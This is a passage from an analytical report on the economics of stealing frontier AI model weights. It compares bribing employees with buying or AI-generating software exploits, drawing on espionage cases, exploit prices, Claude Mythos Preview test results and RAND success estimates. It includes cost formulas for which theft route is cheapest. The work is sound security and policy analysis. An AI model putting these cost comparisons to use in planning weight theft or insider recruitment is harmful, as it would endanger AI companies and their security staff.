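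Ames received an average of about $280,000 a year from Moscow, four times his salary. An engineer who earned $1 million and wanted the same multiple would cost $4 million a year, more than the CIA allegedly offered in 2013. Some of the others in the table accepted payments of $10,000 to $42,000, which that engineer would earn in a few days or weeks.

What an employee would lose by getting caught gives another estimate of the price. If the employee has a probability *p* of getting caught, and would then lose *L* in wealth and future earnings and have the bribe confiscated, the bribe has to be at least *pL*/(1 − *p*) for the employee to break even on average. With a 20% chance of getting caught, someone with $20 million at stake would need $5 million, while a contractor with $500,000 at stake would need $125,000. The formula leaves out prison and conscience, so most people's real price would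 be much higher, and many would refuse any amount.

There is some evidence that better pay reduces spying. Quentel estimated that a 10% rise in a spy's regular wages reduced the information the spy delivered by about 5%. For an IBM engineer earning €52,000 a year, he calculated that a raise of about €5,000 would have deprived East Germany of information worth around €600,000 a year. But this estimate covers how much existing spies delivered, not whether an honest employee would become one, and it can't safely be applied to salaries in the millions. Steven Davis, an economist at the talk, objected that paying everyone more is a weak way to deter the very few who might spy. Quentel agreed that it makes sense mainly where only a few people have access to something valuable, as would be the case at AI companies if they restricted access to their weights.

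Wealth could also make a bribe easier to hide. An extra $500,000 would stand out in an army sergeant's bank account but perhaps not in the account of someone who regularly sells shares. That would remove one reason intelligence services keep payments small, although it wouldn't make a rich employee more interested in the money.

Money is often not the main motive. It was the main or only motive for 37% of Herbig's post-1990 group, compared with 35% for divided loyalties and 15% for disgruntlement. An engineer with strong views about how AI should be developed might help without being paid. High pay may add to resentment if some employees become very rich and others who did similar work do not.

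Family pressure is harder to assess. Herbig found nobody who began spying after 1980 mainly because of coercion. At Quentel's talk, however, the political scientist Erin Baggott Carter said she had heard of people in Chinese espionage cases who committed serious crimes for about $10,000 and later explained that they feared what would happen if they refused. If that is common, some small payments don't show what it would cost to recruit the same person without a threat. Owning company shares would do little to stop an employee from giving in to a threat against relatives abroad.

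The cheapest people to bribe are probably contractors, who may do sensitive work for ordinary pay and own no shares. Coinbase's support agents fit that description, but they could sell customers' data because their job was to look at it. Most contractors at an AI company have no reason to touch the weights, though those who maintain servers, storage or security systems would be worrying exceptions. If a company pays its researchers millions but hires a low-paying supplier for that maintenance, it has raised the price of a bribe for only some of the people who could help a thief.

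## What exposure costs on each route

An attacker pays for an exploit or a bribe every time, but loses something to exposure only if somebody discovers the operation. The expected loss from exposure is therefore the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss that would follow. Outsiders can't reliably estimate either for an attack on an AI company, but past cases show what attackers have lost and who bore the loss.

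### When an approach to an employee fails

A refusal does an attacker little harm unless the employee reports it. If one candidate in ten agrees to help, an intelligence service can expect about nine refusals before it finds a source. If each person who refuses has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one of the nine reports it is 37%, and if each has a 20% chance, it is 87%. These figures are probably too high for a skilled service, which drops many candidates before asking them for anything, so they have nothing to report.

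A single employee who reports a recruitment attempt at a frontier AI company could end the operation, because within a day the company can warn everyone who has suitable access to the weights. The police may also be able to arrest the recruiter. In 2020, a Russian man traveled to the United States to offer a Tesla employee $1 million. The employee reported him, the FBI arrested him, and he pleaded guilty.

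Intelligence officers who work abroad as diplomats have immunity from prosecution, so the host country expels them instead, as Russia did with Ryan Fogle in 2013. The service loses an officer who knows the country, and the officer's government may face a diplomatic dispute. Officers without immunity risk prison. In 2018 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, went to Belgium to meet a GE Aviation engineer he believed he was recruiting, but the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgium arrested and extradited Xu, and in 2022 an American court sentenced him to 20 years. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later.

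### The engineer who sold secrets to the FBI

Investigators can also pose as the buyer. Gregory Justice worked on military and commercial satellites for Boeing. According to The World's *At the center of most spy scandals*, published shortly after his arrest in 2016, he gave thumb drives of satellite information to an undercover FBI agent he took for a Russian intelligence officer. The agent paid him about $3,500.

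Justice pleaded guilty to attempted economic espionage and attempting to violate the Arms Export Control Act, according to the US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor Employee Pleads Guilty to Selling Satellite Secrets*. The judge sentenced him to five years, a few months more than the sentencing guidelines recommended. Prosecutors had wanted a longer sentence, but the judge found too little evidence for one of their allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer who sold military secrets to phony Russian spy sentenced* (2017).

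He received about $58 for each month of his sentence, while Peter Williams, who was sentenced to 87 months for selling his employer's exploits, received about $15,000 per month. Neither man can have expected to serve the time, so the payment a source accepts is a poor measure of the risk they are taking.

Justice told the undercover FBI agent that he needed money for his wife's medical bills, but he was also sending thousands of dollars a month to a woman in Connecticut. Export Law Blog's *America's Worst Spy Sentenced* (2017) described her as an online girlfriend who had sent him pictures of somebody else.

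Cases like these make it harder to recruit an employee even when no sting is under way. An employee who wants to sell weights can't be sure the buyer is real, which should make volunteers rarer and more cautious. A foreign intelligence service also needs time to check that a volunteer is genuine, and the model might be out of date by then.

### Hiding behind a false identity

RAND's 2024 study argues that recruiting people is less risky than many assume. The recruiter can pretend to work for somebody else and to want something else, so a failed approach alerts the company to a threat without telling it which country is responsible. RAND writes that people without experience of recruiting imagine that the recruiter has to reveal who is asking, and that an employee who reported the approach would therefore implicate the state behind it.

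The Justice case supports this argument. If the FBI can pass for Russian intelligence, Russian intelligence can presumably pass for a consulting firm or a campaign for open AI. The case of Korbein Schultz, the US Army sergeant who received $42,000, also supports it. He pleaded guilty, but the public knows his buyer only as a contact believed to live in Hong Kong.

However, that argument is about a failed approach. An attacker who succeeds has to stay in touch with the source, and each message, meeting and payment gives investigators another chance to identify who is behind the operation. China's Ministry of State Security used a chain of agents and helpers to leave $10,000 in a California locker, and American prosecutors still traced the money to the ministry. Williams used a false name and took payment in cryptocurrency, but this didn't protect him or keep his buyer's identity secret. Someone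 who copies weights once and leaves would create fewer traces than a spy who delivers documents for years, but would still need to arrange the job and get paid.

Attackers also face a trade-off between skill and secrecy. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to get physical access to a device, at almost no risk to themselves. But in discussing armed break-ins, it says highly trained agents are easier to trace to their sponsor because few organizations could have trained and equipped them. The same probably applies to recruiters. A hired go-between protects the state from exposure but is less likely than an experienced intelligence officer to win over a well-paid engineer.

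Investigators can link hackers to a country even when the hackers impersonate other people. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign in which a group emailed AI policy specialists under the names of real people. In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee who wanted comments on the military use of the company's model, and from July as two former US officials. Later messages carried malware or tried to obtain passwords. The security company Proofpoint linked the group to China by its malware, servers and choice of targets, even though the group had approached fewer than ten people. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

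This is only a partial test of RAND's argument, because the group was stealing email logins, not recruiting anyone. A recruiter who only talks to people leaves no malware to analyze. But the choice of targets can help identify the attacker on either route, since few organizations could use a frontier model's weights.

A false identity may work well enough even if all it does is create doubt. Seth Jones said in his July 2026 testimony to Congress, *25 Years After 9/11*, that governments are often cautious about naming the state behind a covert operation because they fear escalation or want to protect their own intelligence sources. A victim's government may be fairly sure who was responsible and still do nothing in public.

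### When defenders discover an intrusion

Hackers risk losing their tools, and one careless operation can deprive many others of the same exploit. If an attack on an AI company has a 25% chance of exposing a $5 million exploit chain, the expected loss is $1.25 million, more than the bribes most known spies received. A state with dozens of good chains can accept that loss more easily than a state with only a few, which has a reason to save them for targets with weaker monitoring.

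A rival may also get hold of an exploit and use it. RAND cites research by the security company Check Point that found the Chinese group APT31 had used a zero-day stolen from the Equation Group, which is widely believed to be part of the NSA.

An attacker whose intrusion is discovered can also lose servers and malware. Reusing them saves money but links operations, so defenders who identify a server in one intrusion can search for it in others. Exposure on the human route usually does less damage to other operations. When a company catches a source, the intelligence service's sources at other companies can often continue, unless they shared an officer or a payment method.

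Hackers who stay in their home country are seldom arrested. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and a decade later none had stood trial. In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a hacking contractor in Chengdu, and two officers of China's police ministry. All ten were at large when the charges were announced.

These two cases don't give an arrest rate. Prosecutors often publish charges when they see little chance of an arrest, and keep others secret in the hope that the suspect will travel. Keeping charges secret sometimes works. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man, after he flew to Milan. The United States had accused him of taking part in the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange. For most state hackers, though, the main personal consequence of an indictment is probably that they can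 no longer travel safely to countries that might extradite them.

Sanctions can reach further, because they affect companies as well as individuals. The US Treasury's sanctions on Operation Zero made it harder for the broker to deal with anyone who uses American banks. A state that develops its own exploits is less vulnerable to such measures.

### How long operations go unnoticed

RAND cites weak evidence for its claim that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Its source is the 2017 study of how long zero-days stay secret. Defenders can catch attackers within weeks, for example by noticing an unusual login, even if the flaw the attackers used remains unknown for seven years.

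Some intrusions last a long time. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about 14 months. RAND also cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 sets of malware built to reach air-gapped networks, all suspected to be the work of states. Many ran for years before anyone found them. But these cases are weak evidence of how long a typical intrusion lasts, and an AI company that monitors its weights closely should notice an intruder sooner than most of these victims did.

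Human sources vary even more in how long they last before they are caught. Robert Hanssen began spying in 1979 and the FBI arrested him in 2001, while many later American spies lasted less than a year. The record for both routes leaves out operations that nobody discovered.

A few months of undetected access could be enough to steal model weights, even if the company limits outgoing bandwidth. Late discovery helps the company much less than early discovery, because it can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights the way it can cancel a stolen password.

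Discovery after the theft can still ruin an employee. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about AI while secretly building a business in China, according to David Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. The conviction exposed him to a long prison sentence, though it may not have undone the harm to Google.

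### What changed at AI companies in 2026

AI companies became more likely to catch a spy in 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and the FBI, put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separated the meeting rooms for visitors from those for staff, as Constantin reported from a Financial Times investigation. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets its staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk. Its national security advisory council, set up in 2025, includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

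The office barriers mainly protect conversations, screens and documents. They would do little to stop an employee who can already reach the weights from inside. Vetting and monitoring matter more against recruitment. Vetting may catch an applicant with a false identity, and monitoring can reveal an employee who suddenly starts looking at systems unrelated to their job. Former intelligence officers may also know what a recruitment attempt looks like and make it easy for staff to report one.

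RAND's third security level also calls for a program through which staff can report risks, and for honeypots, which are decoys, such as a fake file of weights, that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Honeypots can expose both intruders and recruited employees, since either may be tempted to open them.

AI companies can fire a spy, but only a government can arrest one, expel a foreign officer or watch what a foreign service does elsewhere. Several witnesses told Congress in 2026 that the US government was behind in this work. The main hearing, on July 21, was part of a yearlong review of threats since the September 11 attacks, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). H.R. McMaster, the former national security advisor, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind, and Frank Cilluffo called for rethinking it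 because the government no longer holds all the important secrets. Defense One noted that the White House had told security agencies to help protect American AI but had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it had for quantum research.

Feith said Washington has no systematic way to notice when a private company's technology becomes valuable enough to attract foreign spies. Too often, officials find out only after the company wins a defense contract, suffers an intrusion or discovers a disloyal employee. This is a bigger problem for small startups than for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose importance is well known. But officials could easily overlook a supplier with access to a frontier company's servers. Feith wants the government to share classified warnings with AI companies and help them vet staff and investigate suspicious cases.

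More screening can also do harm. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reported that some participants at a June hearing cautioned against broad measures aimed at China. If companies treated employees of Chinese origin as suspects, they could lose good researchers. Those who stayed could become less willing to report an approach, for fear of coming under suspicion themselves, which would reduce the risk to a recruiter.

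### Who can afford to be discovered

Exposure matters most to an employee acting alone. Justice and Williams both went to prison, and a rich engineer would also lose a career and perhaps a fortune in shares. Acting from abroad wouldn't reduce this risk much, because the company's access records would still show who could have taken the weights.

Criminal groups are safer if they stay in a country that won't extradite them. They lose that protection if they travel to recruit someone in person, as the man who approached the Tesla employee did. They can instead bribe staff remotely, as the criminals who targeted Coinbase apparently did, but then they have to persuade strangers they never meet. A rival company is more exposed because courts can reach its offices, customers and executives. It could lose far more from a proven theft than it saved on training a model.

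Hostile states have the least to fear from being caught hacking. Their hackers work from inside their own borders, their governments can deny responsibility, and the United States has already sanctioned many of their officials and companies. Sella Nevo, speaking about the theft of commercial secrets, said that getting caught is "not that terrible" for state groups. Stealing a frontier model might provoke a stronger response if the US government saw it as a threat to national security, but nobody has tested this.

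Recruiting an employee is somewhat riskier for such a state, because its officers may have to travel. But it can use false identities and go-betweens, and it may recover a captured officer in an exchange, as China did with Xu Yanjun. The American source stays in prison, so the source runs a much greater risk than the state and may demand more money for it.

An American ally would probably worry more about exposure on both routes. It might depend on the United States for weapons or intelligence, and a dispute over stolen weights could harm it more than the model would help it. A hack would be easier to deny than an intelligence officer caught with an engineer in San Francisco.

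How much a state minds discovery also depends on whether it wants one model or a steady supply. A state that needs only one copy can accept losing its access the next day. If it wants each new model as the company finishes it, keeping its exploit or recruited employee secret is worth much more, because if discovered it could lose access to several future models as well as the tools or the person it used.

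## How AI changes the price of both routes

Since early 2026, AI models have been able to find software flaws and write working exploits for a few thousand dollars in computing fees, and sometimes for much less. Brokers offer far more than that for exploits, although the two figures don't cover the same things. AI may also change the cost of recruiting an employee, but that effect is harder to estimate.

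### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and software developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting copies of the model on isolated machines with a program's source code and asking the model to find a security flaw. After that request, the model worked without human help in almost every case.

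Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, turned flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. However, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed the flaws, and the test setup didn't include the browser's sandbox. Getting past the sandbox alone had cost Hacking Team about $80,000.

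The defenses were on in other tests. In one, the model combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, and wrote an exploit that could give anyone on the internet full control of machines running one file-sharing service. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for remote exploits in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

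The model's failures are just as relevant to stealing weights, which sit on servers, and most cloud servers run Linux. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from outside, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of them into a working exploit. It was much better at raising the permissions of someone who already had an account on the machine, which it did nearly a dozen times by combining two or more flaws. It also found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, but couldn't use it to escape from one. Crowdfense lists $500,000 for a virtual machine escape and $100,000 for an exploit that raises permissions on Linux. In April the model could build only the cheaper of the two, though newer models may do better.

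### What the fees pay for

The table below gives the computing fees for several experiments. The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux figures come from Carlini and colleagues. The Windows figure comes from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested Mythos Preview on N-days, flaws that the maker has fixed but many users haven't yet patched. Anthropic also published the experiment on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. That experiment used older models. The Chrome figures come from *The falling cost of a hack* by Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws and so has an interest in showing that attacks are getting cheap.

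| Target | What the model produced | Computing fees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system | One serious flaw and several dozen other findings | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs |
| FFmpeg, video software | Several important flaws | About $10,000 for several hundred runs |
| A known Linux flaw | An exploit giving a user full control of the machine | Under $1,000 |
| Two known Linux flaws, combined | Same | Under $2,000 |
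| 21 known Windows flaws | Eight exploits giving a user full control | $15,700 |
| 2,849 smart contracts | Two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 | $3,476 |
| One critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Discovery of the flaw, but no exploit | $43 in July 2026, $4.24 in September |

Unsuccessful runs make up most of the cost of a search. The run that found the serious OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the 1,000 runs would find it. If "several dozen" findings means about 40, the whole search cost up to $500 per finding. Even the most serious finding only lets an attacker crash a machine, which doesn't help steal a file. The smart-contract search made $218 more than it cost, before wages.

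Xint's test shows how quickly AI models can become able to find a flaw. Eight months before the September result, the best model had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the Chrome flaw. Going from that failure to a cheap discovery matters more than the later drop in cost from $43 to $4.24, which saves an attacker less than $39 when the list price of a full Chrome chain is $1.5 million. But Xint tested a single flaw it already knew about, so it could tell immediately when a model had succeeded, whereas an attacker would have to check every report. Xint used models that anyone can buy, so restricting access to Mythos Preview didn't keep this ability from attackers for long.

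Forkast, a news site, reported a similarly low figure from another vendor, Quantro Security, whose AI agents produced verified demonstrations of flaws at a median cost of $2.83 each. Forkast noted that this isn't the cost of a real attack.

None of these figures includes wages. Anthropic's researchers had extensive experience with exploits, set up the tests themselves and hired contractors to check the model's reports. Checking may get cheaper, since the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a real attacker has to spend time and money finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

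The Linux exploits in the table are a poor substitute for a $100,000 zero-day. They used flaws that Linux developers had fixed more than a year earlier, and they needed a permission that most well-protected machines don't give ordinary users. Carlini and colleagues say they have zero-day exploits of similar complexity that don't need that permission, but don't give their costs.

Ellis argues that AI helps experts most against the hardest targets. Elite security teams, including Theori, the company behind Xint, built the top three systems in the 2025 final of a US military research agency's contest for AI systems that find flaws. The success of Anthropic's untrained engineers is evidence against Ellis's view, although they had a model that the public couldn't use.

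### Faster fixes and shorter-lived exploits

Software makers can use the same models to fix flaws before attackers find them. Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, while attackers were preparing to exploit it. Ellis calls this the first publicly documented case of an AI agent stopping an exploit before it was used. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly every week instead of every month. According to a digest by IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, Google automated finding and fixing Chrome flaws with AI in July 2026. The digest also includes a result from August, when AI-written patches completely fixed only 26% of complex flaws.

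Software flaws still take longer to fix than to find. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

Each fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit from published Firefox fixes in just under an hour. Mozilla released the corrected browser 18 days after the fix for that flaw appeared in its public code. Organizations then need time to install updates. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organization's computers. An AI company could once expect to force attackers to use zero-days by installing updates within days, but it may now have to install them within hours.

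Faster discovery could also ruin exploits that attackers already own. Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a small New York security firm, argued this in August in *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026). She defines a "half-day" as an exploit for a flaw that the maker doesn't know about yet, in software that AI models examine so closely that the exploit probably won't last. She argues that many of the best exploit researchers now work for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI and help train models on the most widely used software, which is also what attackers most want to break into. A buyer should therefore expect any exploit for that software to have a shorter life. The buyer also has less reason to believe that the exploit is exclusive, because another model may have found the same flaw or the researcher may have used a third party's model to find it.

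AI could make exploits cheaper but also shorten their useful life, which matters more the longer an attacker needs them. Before AI, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw was about 5.7% a year. At that rate, a chain of three flaws would last between five and six years on average before someone else found one of them. If AI raised the rate to 30%, which is only a guess, the chain would last about 11 months on average. If AI also cut the chain's price by 90%, from $5 million to $500,000, the cost per year of use would fall by only about 40%, from about $880,000 to $535,000.

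An attacker who wants to steal a single model might need the chain for only a month, and even at the 30% rate the chain would have a better than 90% chance of lasting that long. A half-day could therefore be good value for that attacker but not for a state that wants to steal every new model for years.

### What attackers did in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, allows a partial test of the half-day argument. Markovic (2026) reported its main figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Monthly public disclosures of flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, or about one in 431, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-day exploitation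 rose from an average of eight a month to 11.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google says the increase in exploited flaws came from attackers quickly turning serious flaws into exploits rather than from "a flood of new zero-days". Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyze published fixes than to discover flaws of their own. The figures only partly support this explanation. The total rose from about 10.6 exploited flaws a month to 17.6, and zero-days account for about three of the additional seven. Exploitation of already public flaws did grow much faster in proportion, from fewer than three a month to nearly seven.

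The doubling of disclosures fits d'Antoine's argument, but it doesn't show how long attackers had known about those flaws, or how many were in the kinds of software brokers buy exploits for. If most zero-days now expired before anyone could use them, zero-day exploitation should have fallen, but it rose by more than a third. Attackers may be using their exploits sooner because they expect to lose them, or AI may be giving them more exploits to use. Google's counts don't show which explanation is right.

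Attackers also benefit from flaws that defenders find. An AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week.

Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, including 212 in programs that run models for users. This fits Sella Nevo's 2024 warning about insecure machine-learning infrastructure. But the count depends partly on how hard people look for flaws, and frontier companies may run different software or install fixes quickly.

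Edge devices, which state espionage groups already favor, could remain a weak point. Ellis acknowledges that AI's benefits for defenders of phones and browsers may not extend to edge devices, and says Google's 2025 data suggest they don't.

### Asking prices and actual sales

If AI were making good exploits plentiful, prices should be falling, but there is little public evidence of what buyers paid in 2026. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on underground sites from January to October. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* that Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers, the website software WordPress for 15% and Fortinet's products for 7%. About a third of the exploits were for running code remotely on someone else's machine, and 27% were for raising an intruder's permissions.

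Some sellers closed deals in less than six hours. But BI.ZONE did not independently confirm that the exploits did what the sellers claimed, and sellers claimed in only a quarter of the advertisements that their exploit worked on current versions of the software. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77% of the flaws on offer never received a public description. These could be real flaws that the software makers still don't know about, or some of them may not exist.

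A few asking prices are public. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a seller wanted $80,000 for an exploit against Joomla, another program for running websites. The company's *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) records another seller asking $11,000 for an exploit in software they didn't name. Neither advertisement shows that anyone paid.

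Brokers have historically paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. At that rate, the seller of an edge-device exploit listed at $100,000 would receive $30,000 to $70,000. But this range is based on older sales that predate Mythos Preview. Peter Williams's $500,000 contract of June 2025, one of the most recent with a known price, also predates it.

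*The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security vendor AISLE, argues that rising prices for the best exploits show that valuable flaws aren't becoming a commodity. But Operation Zero and Crowdfense announced their highest prices in 2023 and 2024, so those increases can't show how the market responded to the AI models of 2026. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found higher asking prices for ready-made access to company networks, but only for the second half of 2025. Sellers were also focusing more on large organizations, which would raise prices even without AI.

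### What AI could do to recruitment

None of the experiments above tested recruitment. Ben Buchanan told Congress that AI is changing human-intelligence operations, but this is an expert's judgment, not a measurement. For now, any estimate of AI's effect on the cost of recruitment has to be based on how an intelligence service spends its time.

AI might help a recruiter search public information for people with the right job, beliefs or money problems. If it halved the time officers spend on each candidate, the earlier estimate of $1.15 million per source, which assumes that one candidate in ten agrees, would fall to $775,000. But if better monitoring also made employees more cautious, so that only one in twenty agreed, the estimate would return to $1.15 million.

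More convincing impersonation probably helps most when an attacker contacts many people. The suspected Chinese hackers who posed as an Anthropic employee approached fewer than ten people, and writing that many messages by hand takes little work. Using AI to contact hundreds of employees would be cheap, but any of them could report the attempt.

Companies could use AI to search staff activity logs for suspicious behavior. False alarms are a problem because spies are rare. In a company with 5,000 employees and one spy, a system that wrongly flags 1% of honest employees each month would produce about 50 false alarms a month. AI could make these cheaper to investigate. Such monitoring also works against hackers posing as employees, so it would make both routes more expensive.

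AI may matter more for what an employee can do after agreeing to help. Mythos Preview was especially good at raising the permissions of someone who already had an account, and every employee has one. An employee who can't reach the weights might use a similar model to get further into the company's systems without knowing how to write an exploit. Recruiters would then have more candidates than the few dozen people with direct access, which could make the search cheaper. But using exploits would also make the employee's activity look more like an intrusion, and the company's approval rules and bandwidth limits could still prevent the theft. How well this would work inside a frontier AI company is unknown.

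### Who benefits most

Hacking has probably become cheaper relative to recruiting, especially for attackers who don't already own exploits. In the earlier example, the exploit chain cost $5 million and the work specific to each target cost $300,000. If AI reduced the cost of the chain to $500,000, an attacker who used it once would pay $800,000 instead of $5.3 million. That is below the $1 million limit of RAND's OC3 class, which includes criminal groups. But AI doesn't reduce the wealth that makes many AI engineers expensive to bribe.

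A state that used the same chain twenty times would save less. Its average cost per operation would fall by about 41%, from $550,000 to $325,000. One more operation with a chain it already owned would still cost $300,000. The state would save more if AI also took over the target-specific work, such as studying a network and moving through it unnoticed.

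## Which route is cheaper for attackers with different resources

Most attempts to steal a frontier model's weights would probably fail, so buying exploits and recruiting an employee are best compared by their average cost per successful theft, counting failed attempts. That cost depends on much more than the price of an exploit chain or a bribe, and it differs greatly between a state and a criminal group.

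### The average cost of a theft

Suppose an exploit chain costs *F* and the attacker uses it in *n* operations against different targets. Each attempt costs *m* in staff time and equipment. It has a chance *q* of exposure, which costs the attacker *L*, and a chance *p* of getting a copy of the weights. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average, or ten if *p* is 10%.

- If the chain still works after a failed attempt, a theft costs *F*/*n* + (*m* + *qL*)/*p* on average.
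- If every attempt destroys the chain, the attacker has to buy another each time, and the cost is (*F* + *m* + *qL*)/*p*.
- If a human source gets a payment *P* only after delivering the weights, the cost is *P* + (*m* + *qL*)/*p*. An attempt on this route is a whole recruitment campaign, in which officers may approach several employees.

The inputs below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real company.

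| Input | Exploit chain | Human source |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chain (*F*) or payment to the source (*P*) | $5 million | $2 million |
| Working cost of each attempt (*m*) | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Chance of exposure in each attempt (*q*) | 20% | 30% |
| Cost of exposure (*L*) | $1 million | $2 million |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*) | 10% | 10% |

The $5 million for exploits is at the low end of what Crowdfense offers for a zero-click iPhone chain, and server exploits have much lower list prices. The $2 million for an employee is more than almost any known American spy received, but it might not tempt an engineer with a fortune in shares. Exposure costs more when the attacker recruits an employee, because the police may arrest someone. The success rate is the least reliable input because nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services has the information to estimate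 it.

The next table shows the average cost of a theft, in millions of dollars, for a range of success rates.

| Route | *p* = 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain shared by twenty operations | 70.25 | 14.25 | 7.25 | 3.75 | 1.65 |
| Chain bought for one operation | 75 | 19 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| New chain for every attempt | 570 | 114 | 57 | 28.5 | 11.4 |
| Human source | 122 | 26 | 14 | 8 | 4.4 |

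At a 10% success rate, a state that shares its exploit chain among twenty operations pays $7.25 million per theft, and an attacker who buys the same chain for one target pays $12 million. Recruiting an employee costs $14 million. Whether that route is cheaper for the single-target attacker depends on the cost of exposure, since recruiting would also cost $12 million if exposure cost about $1.3 million instead of $2 million. For the state, sharing the chain is cheaper regardless, because recruiting would cost $8 million even if exposure cost nothing.

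Success rates affect the total cost more than the price of the chain or the payment to the source. At a 1% success rate, the $5 million chain is less than 7% of what its buyer spends on a theft, and the $2 million payment is less than 2% of the cost of using a source. Almost all of the cost comes from repeated attempts and the exposure they create. The upfront price matters more at higher success rates, and above about 17% the source becomes cheaper than a chain bought for one operation.

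The two routes may have different chances of success. If hacking succeeds 10% of the time, a recruited source would have to succeed 12% of the time to cost the same per successful theft as an exploit chain bought for one target, and about 23% of the time to match a chain shared across targets.

The figure for the shared chain is probably too low. Twenty operations with ten attempts each make 200 attempts. If defenders discover 20% of them, the figure holds only if the chain survives about 40 discoveries. It could, because a company may notice a stolen password or a strange file transfer without learning how the intruder got in. But if every discovery revealed the chain, the state would need about two replacements per theft, and its average cost would rise to about $17 million, more than the source would cost. With these inputs, hacking remains cheaper for the state only if fewer than about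 70% of discoveries reveal the chain. For an attacker with a single target, the limit is about 22%.

AI could change the cost ranking again. If it cut the price of the chain to $500,000, buying a new chain for every attempt would cost $12 million per theft instead of $57 million, and a source, at $14 million, would be the most expensive option. The state with the shared chain would save only $225,000 from this price cut, but it would save $2.5 million if AI halved the working cost of each attempt. Anthropic's experience suggests that this second saving is realistic. Anthropic (2026) argued in a September threat report that commentators pay too much attention to AI-written exploits, and that AI helps attackers more by letting them work faster and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack.

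### RAND's estimates of success

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that defined the OC classes, has the closest thing to a published success rate. It scores the chance of success from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
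| Using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Using known flaws that the target hasn't fixed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extorting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Going through a vendor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Copying a model through its answers (distillation) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Individual zero-days score at least as high as bribery in every class, and a point higher at OC2 and OC4. That one-point advantage is small given how much the experts disagreed about human intelligence. Bribery scores higher than bulk access to zero-days at OC3, which fits the idea that a criminal group can offer somebody money but can't stockpile exploits as a state can.

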